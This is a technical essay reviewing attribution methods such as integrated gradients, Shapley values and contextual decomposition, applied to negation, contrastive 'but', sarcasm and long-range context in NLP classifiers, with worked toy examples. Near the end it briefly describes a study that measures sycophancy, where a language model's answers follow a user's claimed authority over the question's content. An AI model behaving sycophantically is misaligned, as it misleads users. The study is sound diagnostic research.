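English also negates with prefixes and suffixes, as in "unintended" and "effortless". This makes the tokenizer part of the problem, since it may not separate the prefix or suffix from the rest of the word. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, tested tokenizers on 2,089 such words. The best one, from the T5 family, made the negative prefix or suffix a separate token in about 75% of them.

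Truong and colleagues also used integrated gradients on Flan-T5-xxl, a model with 11 billion parameters, with the probability of its answer as the target. When the task was to label a word's sentiment, negative prefixes that turned a positive or neutral root into a negative word got high scores. They take this as a sign that the prefix flips the sentiment of the root. The scores would fit a model that treats "un" as a bad token just as well, so they don't distinguish the composing model from the shortcut model. The shortcut is a real possibility, because Flan-T5 labeled too many neutral words with negative affixes as negative. The heatmaps also covered only selected examples.

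A better test would include words like "fearless", where the suffix negates something bad. If the model combines the meanings of a word's parts, the suffix should get a score in the opposite direction from an affix that negates something good. This is like comparing "not good" with "not bad", but within single words.

When the task was instead to decide whether a word contained a negation, Truong and colleagues found no clear pattern in the scores. Yet Flan-T5 was 92% accurate on this task when the prompt included instructions and examples. The scores may lack a pattern partly because the answer depends on the prefix and root together. "De" negates in "decentralize" but not in "deserve", and "un" means nothing in "uncle". When the researchers attached real negative affixes to invented words, as in "dis-roagly", three models classified only 43 to 63% of them as negations, even though the tokenizers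 had separated the affixes correctly. The models evidently relied on information about the whole word, and that information isn't located in any one of its tokens.

Inserting a hyphen, as in "un-intended", helped both the tokenizers and the models. LLaMA-2 recognised 96% of negated words with the hyphen, up from 77%. Without the hyphen, some prefixes do not get their own token, so no method that scores tokens can score them separately. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "anticlinal" into "antic", "l" and "inal".

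## Contrastive conjunctions in sentiment analysis

"But" is a contrastive conjunction, a word that joins opposing clauses. "Not" usually acts on a word or a short phrase, whereas "but" acts on whole clauses. In "The acting is superb, but the plot is a mess", both clauses express an opinion, and the second usually outweighs the first. "But" has no sentiment of its own, but it affects how much each clause contributes to the overall sentiment.

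There is no obvious way to colour a heatmap for "The acting is superb, but the plot is a mess." "Superb" is a word of praise, yet the review is negative overall. "But" seems to count against the film here, yet it counts in the film's favour in "The plot is a mess, but the acting is superb."

### A worked example

Let $p$ be 1 if the text contains the positive clause and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ and $q$ be the same for the word "but" and the negative clause. A model in which "but" cancels the clause before it could compute

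$$s = p(1 - c) - q$$

The praise alone gives 1, the two clauses without "but" give 0, and the full sentence gives −1.

With the empty text as the baseline, all three variables equal $\alpha$ along the path. The slope for $p$ is $1 - \alpha$, which averages ½. The slope for $c$ is $-\alpha$, which averages −½, and the slope for $q$ is −1 throughout. Integrated gradients therefore assigns +½ to the praise, −½ to "but" and −1 to the criticism. The scores sum to −1, as completeness requires.

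The praise scores +½ even though deleting it from the full sentence leaves the output at −1. This score comes from the earlier parts of the path, where "but" is only partly present. At $\alpha = 0.1$, "but" cancels only a tenth of the praise, so more praise still raises the output. The slope for $p$ reaches 0 only at the real input, where "but" is fully present. Shapley values are the same here because the praise is added before "but" in half of the orders.

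Other methods give the praise different scores. Occlusion gives it 0. Archipelago, the method in *How does this interaction affect me?*, gives it +1 because it places the phrase alone in the baseline and measures the change in output.

| Method | Praise | "but" | Criticism | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | +½ | −½ | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline containing "but" | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
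| Occlusion | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Each part alone in the baseline | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The +½ is correctly calculated as the praise's fair share of the change from an empty text to the full sentence, in which the praise and "but" have equal and opposite effects. But few users want to know that share. The relevant value is +1 if they want to know whether the model recognises praise, and 0 if they want to know whether the praise improved this review's rating. Because that value is 0, it would be wrong to read +½ as meaning that the praise softened this model's verdict.

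The second row of the table suggests keeping "but" in the baseline as a remedy. The word is then fully present along the whole path, the slope for $p$ is 0 throughout, and the scores describe what each clause adds to a sentence that already contains "but". However, "but" itself necessarily gets a score of 0.

As with "not", an additive model can give the same scores. Here that model is $\tfrac12 p - \tfrac12 c - q$, where "but" is just a mildly negative word. Reversing the clauses distinguishes the two models, because "but" then scores +½ in the cancelling model, where it now removes the criticism, and still scores −½ in the additive model.

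### How people read "but"

The worked example assumes that "but" cancels the first clause completely. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016) built a similar assumption into neural sentiment classifiers. Under its "A-but-B" rule, a sentence of this form should have the same sentiment as B, on the grounds that the clause after "but" generally dominates.

Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, measured how well people agree about the sentiment of sentences with contrast or negation. They took 447 sentences from the SST2 test set, 210 with an A-but-B structure and the rest with negations. Nine people rated each one as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). If averages from 0.34 to 0.66 count as neutral, 70 of the sentences were neutral, although SST2 has no neutral label. Only 213 sentences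 met a stricter standard for clear sentiment, an average above 0.9 or below 0.1. To meet it, at least eight of the nine people had to choose the same side, and the ninth could not choose the opposite side.

Their examples show how the rule can fail:

- For "the fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious", seven people chose neutral, one positive and one negative. The rule makes it negative.
- One review praises De Niro and McDormand but complains that the story sabotages their screen time. SST2 labels it positive, against the rule. Five of the nine people rated it negative and only one positive.
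- Another calls the film *Wasabi* slight but says it should go down well enough with popcorn. SST2 labels it positive, in line with the rule, but nobody rated it positive and five people rated it negative.

Krishna and colleagues don't report neutral ratings separately for "but" and negation, so the share of disputed "but" sentences is unknown. Two of the researchers were also raters, in an unpaid group that helped speed up the work.

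People may disagree about such sentences even when they understand both clauses the same way. *SeedBERT* (2022) describes a study in which annotators watched short video clips with transcripts and named the emotions expressed. They agreed fairly well on which emotions were present but much less on which was the main one. For one clip, two chose happiness, two chose anger and one chose disgust. The paper suggests that they attended to different parts of the sentence. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the fight-scenes review, where the fun and the tedium are both clear and only their relative weight is in doubt.

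The rule also carries over poorly to some other texts. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) found that adding it to a classifier lowered performance on a set of customer reviews. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) still uses the rule to help a model learn from crowd workers' unreliable labels, which risks treating real disagreement as noise.

### How models treat the first clause

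Early neural classifiers handled "but" badly, and pretraining helped more than the rule that the clause after "but" determines the sentence's sentiment. Krishna and colleagues trained each model from 100 random starting points because the accuracy of a single design varied between 83.5% and 87.2%. Training a network to imitate the rule hardly helped, but applying the rule to a trained network's outputs raised its accuracy on A-but-B sentences from 78.7% to 83.4%. A network with word vectors from ELMo, an early pretrained language model, reached 86.5% without the rule, and applying the rule then made no significant difference. ELMo's vectors had apparently let the network learn most of what the rule could add.

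In *SentiBERT*, Yin, Meng and Chang (2020) used a harder test on "X but Y" sentences whose clauses had different sentiments. They counted a model as correct only if it labelled X, Y and the whole sentence correctly as positive, neutral or negative. A version of BERT did this for 26.1% of the sentences, and SentiBERT, a variant that follows the sentence's grammatical structure, did it for 30.7%. These figures are now of historical interest, and they understate how often the models labelled each part correctly. If errors on the three labels were independent, a model that got each label right 64% of the time would score about 26%.

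Neither result shows whether the model discounted the first clause. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) studied this in BERT in *Towards Symbolic XAI*. Their method first divides the output into one term for each set of words, for example by using Harsanyi dividends. A user then writes a query, which is a logical formula about which words are present or absent, and the method adds up the terms for all the sets that satisfy it.

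In the worked example, the dividends are +1 for the praise, −1 for the criticism and −1 for the praise together with "but". The query "praise without 'but'" therefore gives +1, and "praise with 'but'" gives −1. A query for the praise, with or without "but", gives their sum, 0, which is the occlusion score. The separate queries show that this 0 comes from two effects that cancel.

Schnake and colleagues also search for the query that best fits a sentence, meaning the one whose pattern of true and false across the sets correlates best with the terms. To keep the search manageable, they use only sets of up to four tokens and allow at most two ANDs in a query. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best query is "delightfully" AND NOT "strange it is". They ran the search on 36 sentences in which the second clause agreed with the target class and the first opposed it. The best query included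 words from the second clause in 83.9% of cases and excluded words from the first in 93.5%. (These percentages fit 26 and 29 sentences out of 31 but no whole numbers out of 36, so some sentences may have dropped out.)

Schnake and colleagues then gave BERT only the clause after "but". On 410 sentences, its accuracy was 84.39%, compared with 84.63% on the full sentences, a difference of one sentence. They conclude that the model ignores the first clause.

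That conclusion is too strong, because a model can discount the first clause without ignoring it. The second clause clearly prevails, since BERT could hardly have reached 84.63% on sentences with opposing clauses if it had weighted both equally. But suppose "but" cancels only half of the praise, so that $s = p(1 - \tfrac12 c) - q$. The full sentence then scores −½ and the second clause alone scores −1. Both scores are negative, so the two accuracies would be the same, even though the praise halves the size of the negative score. Detecting this would require comparing the logits for each sentence with and without its first clause. The selection of sentences also matters, because the second clause alone always pointed to the target class.

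### A test based on the rule

*PERCY* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2023) used attribution scores to test whether classifiers follow the rule, because a classifier can predict the right label for the wrong reason. In "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible", for example, it might predict negative because of the word "bad" in the first clause.

A sentence passes their test if the classifier labels it correctly and the tokens of the clause that should prevail have a higher average contribution, by a statistically significant margin. The second clause should prevail with "but" and "yet", and the first with "though" and "while". The researchers computed the contributions using integrated gradients, an approximation of Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple additive model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text.

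All 40 of Gupta and colleagues' classifiers passed on fewer than 25% of the test sentences, including some with an accuracy above 98%. With integrated gradients, the best result was 21.7% on film reviews and 23.4% on tweets. The classifiers' ranking by this test was almost unrelated to their ranking by accuracy. They conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a classifier has learned the rule.

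The conclusion is reasonable, but the low pass rates are weak evidence against the classifiers. The worked example would fail the test even though it follows the rule perfectly. Suppose "superb" gets the whole +½ of its four-word clause, "mess" gets the whole −1 of its five-word clause, and every other word gets 0. The second clause has the higher average in absolute terms. But when a single word has all of a clause's score, the standard error of the average is as large as the average itself, so an ordinary t-test would find no significant difference even if "mess" scored a hundred times as much as "superb".

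Some of the test sentences also contain no real contrast. One calls *Heaven* "a gorgeously strange movie" and then says that it refuses to spell things out for viewers. The sentence is labeled positive, so a classifier can reasonably rely on the first clause. Gupta and colleagues show that the three attribution methods rank the classifiers similarly, so the choice of method is less of a concern, but the other problems would affect all three.

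### Explaining a disputed label

An attribution explains the model's output, so a dispute about the label doesn't change which explanation is faithful. Seven of nine people thought the fight-scenes review was neutral, while the cancelling model would rate it −1. The correct explanation of that rating would still be that "but" cancelled the praise.

The dispute does matter for plausibility, because someone who follows the A-but-B rule expects only "it grows tedious" to be highlighted, while someone who finds the review neutral expects both clauses to be. No single set of highlights can serve as the reference for both. A test such as PERCY, which requires the "right" label and the "right" clause, makes sense only for sentences on which people agree. The ELMo network of Krishna and colleagues was 93.1% accurate on the 213 clearest sentences and 87.6% accurate on nearly all of the 447, so some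 of its apparent errors were on sentences that people also found hard to classify.

For disputed sentences, attribution can also help distinguish mixed sentiment from a lack of sentiment. A two-class classifier has no neutral class, so its logits for a mixed review and a bland one can be equally close to zero. The model $s = p - q$, which does not treat "but" specially, gives 0 both for a text with praise and criticism and for a text with neither. Integrated gradients gives +1 and −1 in the first case and only zeros in the second. A user can then see that the first 0 comes from praise and criticism cancelling out, and decide whether the text needs a person's judgement.

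### Contextual decomposition

In a heatmap of words, the effect of a clause is spread over its tokens. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed contextual decomposition, which scores any chosen phrase as a unit. They designed it for LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. At step $t$, an LSTM updates its memory $m_t$ and its output vector $h_t$:

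$$m_t = k_t \odot m_{t-1} + a_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the new content, and $\odot$ means that matching entries are multiplied. The gates $k_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on. The procedure for a phrase is:

1. Split the memory and the output vector into two parts at every step. One part, $\beta$, comes from the phrase alone, and the other, $\gamma$, involves at least some other words.
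2. Rewrite each gate as a sum of contributions. Gates apply a curved function to a sum of inputs, so the method uses Shapley values to find each input's contribution. For $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$, the contribution of $y_1$ is $\tfrac12[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)]$.
3. Multiply out the products in the update. Terms that involve only the phrase go to $\beta$, and terms that mix it with other words go to $\gamma$.
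4. After the last token, multiply $\beta$ by the matrix that produces the logits. The result is the phrase's score.

Applying the same idea to the worked example expands $p(1-c) - q$ into $p - pc - q$. When the phrase being scored is the praise, $p$ belongs to $\beta$ and $-pc$ belongs to $\gamma$ because it involves "but", so the praise scores +1. The interaction between the praise and "but" comes from scoring the longer phrase "The acting is superb, but", which scores 0. Subtracting the separate scores for the praise (+1) and "but" (0) leaves −1. Murdoch and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to show that their LSTM had learned negation.

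One example of contrast with "but" is a film review that first says it is "easy to love Robin Tunney", then that her choices get harder and harder to understand. An LSTM rated the review negative. Of five attribution methods, only contextual decomposition marked the first half as positive.

They then took all SST reviews in which a phrase making up one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. The measure runs from 0, for no separation, to 1. The table compares these results with a single-word test, which correlates each method's scores with the weights of a simple additive classifier.

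| Method | Single words (correlation) | Long phrases (separation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition, an earlier LSTM method | 0.49 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients was nearly the best method for single words but one of the worst for long phrases. When Murdoch and colleagues added up its word scores, 87% of the positive phrases came out negative. The worked example doesn't explain this, because the praise scores +½ there. The cause may be the baseline, which was a row of full stops. If the LSTM rated that row as fairly positive, every score in a negative review would shift downwards. Murdoch and colleagues chose this baseline only after long experimentation and advice from the method's creators. Even so, numerical problems made about 6% of the results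 unusable on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops.

The comparison's design also favours contextual decomposition. SST's annotators saw each phrase without the rest of its sentence, so their labels measure what the phrase means on its own, which is also what contextual decomposition tries to measure. Schnake and colleagues showed with BERT that scores for phrases without their context matched the SST labels better than scores in context did. On longer film reviews, where annotators had read the whole text before marking the evidence, scores in context matched the annotations better.

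So a separation of 0.74 is good evidence that the method can recover a clause's own sentiment, but not that the clause had that effect on the final rating. Running the LSTM on the clause alone is a simpler way to find its sentiment, but Murdoch and colleagues did not include this in their comparison.

*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that the split between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ only approximates a phrase's true effect, and that assigning all the interactions to $\gamma$ introduces further error. The scores of separate phrases also need not add up to the change in output. In the worked example, they add up to 0 instead of −1 because no phrase's score includes the interaction.

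### Integrated Directional Gradients

Contextual decomposition depends on the internal structure of an LSTM and is hard to apply to transformers. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, proposed a method that needs only gradients. It takes its groups from a parse tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar in which words form phrases and phrases form clauses. The single numbers in each embedding also count as groups. The method works in four steps:

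1. For each group $S$, take the difference between the input and the baseline, with zeros everywhere outside the group. Call this vector $z_S$.
2. Average the slope of the output in the direction of $z_S$ along the usual straight path from baseline to input.
3. Take the absolute values of these averages and divide them by their total, so that they add up to 1. Each result is the group's "dividend". (Despite the name, it isn't a Harsanyi dividend.)
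4. Give each group a value equal to its own dividend plus the dividends of all the groups inside it.

The whole sentence therefore always has a value of 1. Sikdar and colleagues use the sign from step 2 to colour the groups. In their example "Frenetic but not really funny", which the model XLNet rated negative, "Frenetic but" has a value of 0.407 and "not really funny" has a value of 0.454. In a longer review, the method coloured the first clause, about a film being "literate and smart", positive and the whole sentence negative, as a reader would expect.

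But the method doesn't measure interactions. The average slope in step 2 is

$$\text{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla f \cdot \frac{z_S}{\lVert z_S \rVert}\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{\lVert z_S \rVert}\sum_{i \in S} \text{IG}_i$$

which is just the sum of the group's integrated gradients scores divided by the length of $z_S$. Two models with the same integrated gradients scores therefore get the same results, even if one combines words and the other only adds them up. In the worked example, the only interaction is between the praise and "but". Grouping these two gives $(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12)/\sqrt2 = 0$. "But" and the criticism don't interact at all, yet grouping them gives $(-\tfrac12 - 1)/\sqrt2 \approx -1.06$.

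The figures for "Frenetic but not really funny" show the same pattern. "Frenetic" has a value of 0.269 and "but" has 0.137, which add up to 0.406, almost exactly the 0.407 for "Frenetic but". The values of the two halves of the sentence add up to 0.861, which is also their combined value. Above the token level, joining words into a phrase never adds more than about 0.001, although the sentence is negative largely because of how "but" and "not" affect the other words. One reason is that the eight tokens contain 6,144 single numbers, each with its own dividend, and together these outweigh the few phrases.

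Some of the method's axioms also suit "but" poorly. Sikdar and colleagues assume that features cooperate, so the value of a group must be at least the sum of the values of its parts. Yet "The acting is superb, but" is weaker praise than "The acting is superb".

They chose not to test their method quantitatively, arguing that deleting words gives a model inputs unlike its training data. Their method has a similar problem because it follows the same path through blended embeddings as integrated gradients.

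In the master's thesis *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, Ballestero Ribó (2025) tested integrated directional gradients on a BERT model that detects hate speech. People had highlighted words in the dataset as reasons for the label. For single words, the method's scores were less faithful than those of integrated gradients and Shapley values, but they agreed best with the human highlights.

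The formula may explain this, because a word's score is mostly the sum of the absolute values of the average gradients for the numbers in its embedding. The score leaves out the signs and the distance from the baseline, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a word more than what the word contributed. People's highlights have no signs either, which may help the scores resemble them.

Ballestero Ribó also found that the scores for phrases were highly faithful. This is partly expected, because a phrase always has at least as high a value as any phrase inside it, and deleting more words tends to change the output more. A fairer test would compare phrases of the same length.

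## Sarcasm and meaning that no token carries

A sentence that contrasts two opinions with "but" states both of them. A sarcastic comment often states only one, and readers supply the other from what they know about the subject, the speaker or the conversation. An attribution method cannot score that knowledge unless it is in the input.

### Explicit and implicit incongruity

Much of the research on sarcasm looks for incongruity, a clash between the literal meaning of the words and something else. *Was that Sarcasm?* (Bagga, Bernard et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds. Explicit incongruity is a clash between sentiment words, as in "I love being ignored", where "love" is positive and "ignored" is negative. A program can find such clashes by counting how often a word follows one of opposite sentiment. In implicit incongruity, one side of the clash is a phrase without sentiment words. Bagga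 et al. give the example of someone who adores a paper so much that they made a doggy bag out of it. "Adore" is the only sentiment word, and the reader has to infer that the rest is an insult.

The distinction comes from *Harnessing Context Incongruity for Sarcasm Detection* (Joshi, Sharma and Bhattacharyya, 2015). Its system could handle "Being stranded in traffic is the best way to start my week", because it is common knowledge that being stranded is unpleasant. The paper excluded "Wow! You are so punctual", which is sarcastic only if the person is late. A comment can also clash with an earlier message in the conversation. We can call all these cases implicit, because the text of each comment lacks something the reader needs.

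### Knowledge gets no score

Wen and Rezapour (2025), in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, print a Reddit comment that consists of three words: "The system works." It could be sincere or sarcastic. Suppose a classifier has learned from political forums that people who write this usually mean the opposite. Let $s$ be 1 if the text contains "system" and 0 otherwise, let $w$ be the same for "works", and let the logit for sarcasm be

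$$f = 4sw$$

With an empty text as the baseline, the slope for both "system" and "works" is $4\alpha$, which averages 2 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives 2 to each of these words and 0 to "The" and the full stop.

The scores add up to 4, as completeness requires, so the heatmap looks like a full explanation even though it leaves out what makes the comment sarcastic, the knowledge that people say this ironically. The classifier stores that knowledge as a weight of 4, learned in training, and integrated gradients scores only inputs. If the classifier had learned from a forum where people praise the system sincerely, the weight might be 0, which would make every score 0 for the same text.

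Other background knowledge does not appear in the explanation at all. If most comments in the training data were sarcastic, the classifier might give even an empty text a logit of 3, so that $f = 3 + 4sw$. The scores would still add up to 4, because completeness only requires them to sum to the change from the baseline.

A pair score is more useful when the incongruity is explicit. In "I love being ignored", it could show that "love" and "ignored" matter together, and a reader can see why. For "The system works.", it would show that "system" and "works" matter only together, which is true of this classifier but doesn't explain why the combination is sarcastic.

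Wen and Rezapour object that word-based explanations can give every word a similar weight when a comment has no strong sentiment words, which leaves people little to interpret. The example fits their objection, since the two content words get equal scores. The scores are still correct for this classifier, but an additive classifier (here $f = 2s + 2w$) would get the same scores, as with "not good".

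### Llama-2 on Reddit comments

The most direct test of integrated gradients on sarcasm is part of a larger study, *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025). The study used comments from Reddit's politics forum, 13,668 for training and 3,406 for testing, half of them sarcastic. The commenters labelled their own sarcasm by ending a comment with "/s". Each input contained the earlier thread, then the reply to classify, then a separator made of line breaks and hash signs.

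Gole and Miranskyy trained 216 versions of Llama-2, an older family of open models from Meta, with different settings. The best, which had 13 billion parameters, classified 83.5% of the test comments correctly, about the same as the 83% average of five people in an earlier study. They then applied layer integrated gradients to some of its correct and incorrect predictions. This variant computes scores from the vectors at a chosen layer of the network. At the embedding layer, it is the same as the procedure for text described earlier.

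The scores typically went to uninformative tokens, such as the marker that opens every input and the separator. Gole and Miranskyy report this in one sentence, without heatmaps or scores, and don't state the baseline, the layer or the number of comments. Several causes could produce the result:

- **A poor baseline.** If the baseline also blanked out the start marker and the separator, some of the change in output came from turning a malformed input into a normal one. Keeping these tokens in the baseline, as Potts did with RoBERTa's markers, would reduce their scores to zero.
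- **An attention sink.** Transformers tend to put much attention on the first token whatever it says, and Liu and colleagues found that this concentrated integrated gradients scores on the earliest tokens. It could explain the score of the start marker, but not that of a separator at the end.
- **Real reliance on the separator.** Llama-2 reads from left to right, and classifiers built on such models usually take their answer from the last position. Blanking out the separator could then disrupt the answer, even though the separator has nothing to do with sarcasm.
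- **A late layer.** After a few layers, the vector at the separator contains information from the thread and the reply. A high score there could be credit for the words that came before it.

The study doesn't separate these causes. The start marker can't distinguish sarcastic from sincere comments. It is the same in every input and has no text before it, so Llama-2 always computes the same vector for it. Comparing the scores for a sarcastic and a sincere reply to the same thread would be one way to remove such constant effects.

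A final token can get credit for a whole sentence. *Reasoning with Sarcasm by Reading In-between* (2018) examined the attention weights of an LSTM on "I totally love being ignored!!" All the weight fell on "!!", and the same happened with the last token of many other texts. The LSTM had read the whole sentence by that point, so the vector for "!!" could already contain the clash between "love" and "ignored". Attention applied directly to word embeddings focused on "love" but not on "ignored". A network built to compare every pair of words focused on both.

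### What SHAP added

Gole and Miranskyy also applied SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, to the same Llama-2 model. Here SHAP scored ordinary words, and one person interpreted the scores. They print five examples and derive three kinds of error from them.

In some cases the label looks wrong. The reply "ummmm, awesome!" seems sarcastic but is labelled as not sarcastic. In others, the error seems to come from how the model processed the text. For one sarcastic reply, the second word pushed the output towards "sarcastic", but the earlier post pushed it further the other way, so the model misclassified the reply. The model correctly classified a sincere reply to the same post, and Gole and Miranskyy credit the push from the post. But a push that is similar for both replies can't help the model tell them apart.

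The remaining errors seemed to come from missing background knowledge. After a post reporting that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Clinton, someone replied, "I'm officially an atheist now". The model didn't detect the sarcasm. The mention of the actor pushed the prediction towards "sarcastic", but the mention of atheism had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Gole and Miranskyy suggest that the model lacked, or didn't use, the knowledge that Freeman played God in the film *Bruce Almighty*.

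This is a reasonable guess, but it comes from the person reading the heatmap. The scores show which words pushed the prediction in which direction, and fit many other explanations. One test would be to add "who played God in *Bruce Almighty*" to the post. If the prediction changed to "sarcastic", the missing fact would be a much better supported explanation. If it didn't, the model might already have that information and still misclassify the post.

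SHAP's highlights are easier to interpret, which makes them more plausible. Gole and Miranskyy did not delete the highlighted tokens to see whether the output changed, so their results do not show that SHAP is more faithful than integrated gradients for this model.

The evidence on integrated gradients and sarcasm is therefore limited to one brief observation about one model and one political forum. Later studies have applied the method to related tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used it on a classifier of toxic comments and reports weak, diffuse scores when the classifier missed subtle or implicit toxicity. One would expect similar scores for sarcasm, but completeness may explain why they are weak. If the classifier rates both the comment and the baseline as harmless, there is little change in output to distribute among the tokens, whether the toxicity is subtle or not.

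*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) measures how far a model's answer depends on a user's claim to authority rather than on the content of the question. It divides the positive scores of the authority tokens by the total positive scores of the authority and content tokens. Leaving out formatting tokens keeps line breaks from dominating the result, but it can also hide that formatting tokens received most of the credit. If they had 90 points and the other two groups had 5 each, the share would be 0.5, the value for balanced influence.

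### Including the earlier message

If the clash is with an earlier message, adding that message to the input gives the missing half tokens of its own. Let $p$ be 1 if the input contains a post that makes "The system works." sarcastic, and let $f = 4psw$. The scores then depend on what the baseline leaves out:

| Baseline | Post | "system" | "works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything empty | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
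| Post kept, comment empty | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Comment kept, post empty | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows explain the same prediction. For sarcasm, the last row is often the most useful because it measures how much the post changed the classifier's prediction for a fixed comment. Replacing the post with a neutral one would be more natural than leaving it empty.

Before gradient methods were common in this field, researchers tried to answer the same question with attention weights. In *The Role of Conversation Context for Sarcasm Detection in Online Interactions*, Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan (2017) used one LSTM to encode the earlier message and another to encode the reply, with attention weights on whole sentences. For 85 sarcastic replies from a debate forum, they asked five crowd workers each to pick the sentences in the earlier message that had provoked the sarcasm. The sentence with the most attention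 matched the workers' majority choice 41% of the time.

Some matches were easy to understand. One message included "I've held my tongue on this as long as I can", and the reply mocked the writer for rarely doing so. In another case, the model gave the most attention to a sentence containing "disgusting", but the workers preferred one about somebody's mother, which the reply had referred to.

It's unclear how much the network used the earlier message. Adding that message raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 70.2 to 73.7 for sarcastic replies but lowered it from 69.5 to 67.0 for sincere ones. Ghosh and colleagues advise caution because a network's decision may not depend only on its attention weights.

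An extended study, *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018), casts more doubt on the 41%. All five workers made exactly the same selection in only 3% of cases, so there was often no clear human answer to match. In a second experiment, workers chose the sentence in the reply that best expressed the sarcasm. The sentence with the most attention matched their choice in 25% of forum replies and 13% of Reddit replies. The replies had three to seven sentences, so a random pick would match 14% to 33% of the time. Attention did no better than chance on Reddit, though the workers agreed with one another reasonably well on this task.

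The study also found that the networks missed sarcasm that depended on knowledge outside the conversation. They had trouble with numbers too, as in a reply to someone who insisted that the earth is 150 years old and never ages: "My mother has been 39, for the last 39 years."

Other attention studies rely on a few examples. Mishra, Kaushik and Dey (2020), in *Bi-ISCA*, show four Reddit pairs, all of which their model classified correctly. In one, attention linked "traumatized" in a post about an abused dog with "amazing" in the reply. In *Attentional Multi-Reading Sarcasm Detection* (2018), the model linked "gun" in a sarcastic reply with "shoots" in the earlier message, but the paper acknowledges that attention alone didn't explain the prediction. It therefore took a step towards gradient methods by measuring how sensitive the prediction was to each attention weight, again for a single example.

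### Explaining a comment by similar comments

Wen and Rezapour propose comparing a comment with similar ones instead of scoring its words. Their classifier works in these steps:

1. A language model such as RoBERTa turns the comment, together with the post it answers, into a vector $e$.
2. The classifier compares $e$ with 20 prototypes for each class. These are vectors $p_j$ that start as the centres of clusters of training comments and change during training.
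3. It converts each distance into a similarity, approximately $\exp(-\lVert e - p_j\rVert^2 / \sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ controls how fast similarity falls with distance.
4. A final layer combines the similarities into a probability of sarcasm.

Wen and Rezapour replace each prototype with the vector of the nearest training comment, so a user can read the comments that the classifier uses for comparison. The classifier also compares the sentiment words and the rest of the comment separately with prototypes for positive and negative sentiment. During training, an extra term encourages the two parts to differ in sentiment when the comment is sarcastic. Adding this term raised accuracy on Reddit comments from 80.2% to 82.4%.

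One of their examples is a reply to news that an Australian state might ban cigarettes for anyone born after 2000. The commenter agrees, "because drug prohibition always work so well". With RoBERTa, the nearest prototype, at a distance of 0.97, is a comment on plain cigarette packaging, "I'm sure that'll stop people from smoking". The second, at 1.08, is about gun control in Australia. The third, at 1.14, is "The system works.", a reply to someone who wants some people dead but won't break the law for fear of prison.

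The comment on packaging is a helpful explanation because it makes the same kind of joke about the same kind of law, and a reader can recognise the shared attitude without highlighted words. But it and the comment about gun control also share a topic with the input, so we can't tell from the distances whether the classifier responded to the sarcasm or to Australia and bans. With $\sigma = 1$, the three similarities would be 0.39, 0.31 and 0.28, so no single comment would dominate. The example also omits the weights of the final layer and the sentiment prototypes, both of which affect the prediction.

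Wen and Rezapour support their claim that the explanations are more intuitive with two such cases, in which they themselves highlighted the matching words. They did not test the explanations with users or measure their faithfulness. The final layer does use the similarities, which is an advantage over an explanation added afterwards, but the language model that determines similarity remains unexplained. Integrated gradients could help, with the similarity to one prototype as the target. High scores for "Australian" and "ban" would suggest a match on topic.

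*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) is also motivated by the complaint that nobody can tell what information sarcasm detectors rely on. Its system combines a small trained model with several language models, which in separate steps describe what the text says, infer the situation, predict what would normally follow, measure how far the text departs from that prediction and judge the speaker's intention. For "You are so punctual", the expectation that a late person gets no praise could become an intermediate output that a user can read and change. An attribution method could score that output if the final decision takes it as an input, but it cannot do so while the same knowledge exists only in a model's weights.

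## Long-range dependencies

The post that makes a reply sarcastic may be a hundred tokens away. In a long chat or a set of search results, the text that determines an output may be thousands of tokens away. Distant text, unlike background knowledge, is part of the input, so an attribution method can score it. But the method may give most of the score to the first or last tokens, divide it among repetitions of the same fact, or assign it to text the model has just written instead of the earlier text behind it.

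### Attention sinks

Each attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the tokens it can attend to. The usual explanation of attention sinks is that when none of these tokens is relevant, the weight must still go somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first token because it is the only one that every position can attend to. This does no harm in itself, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still have little effect on the output.

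Integrated gradients can be unreliable when its path starts from an input of all zeros. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, a description of a person and looked for the tokens that led it to predict the person was "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia". Integrated gradients gave much higher scores to the earliest tokens, and "Columbia" no longer stood out.

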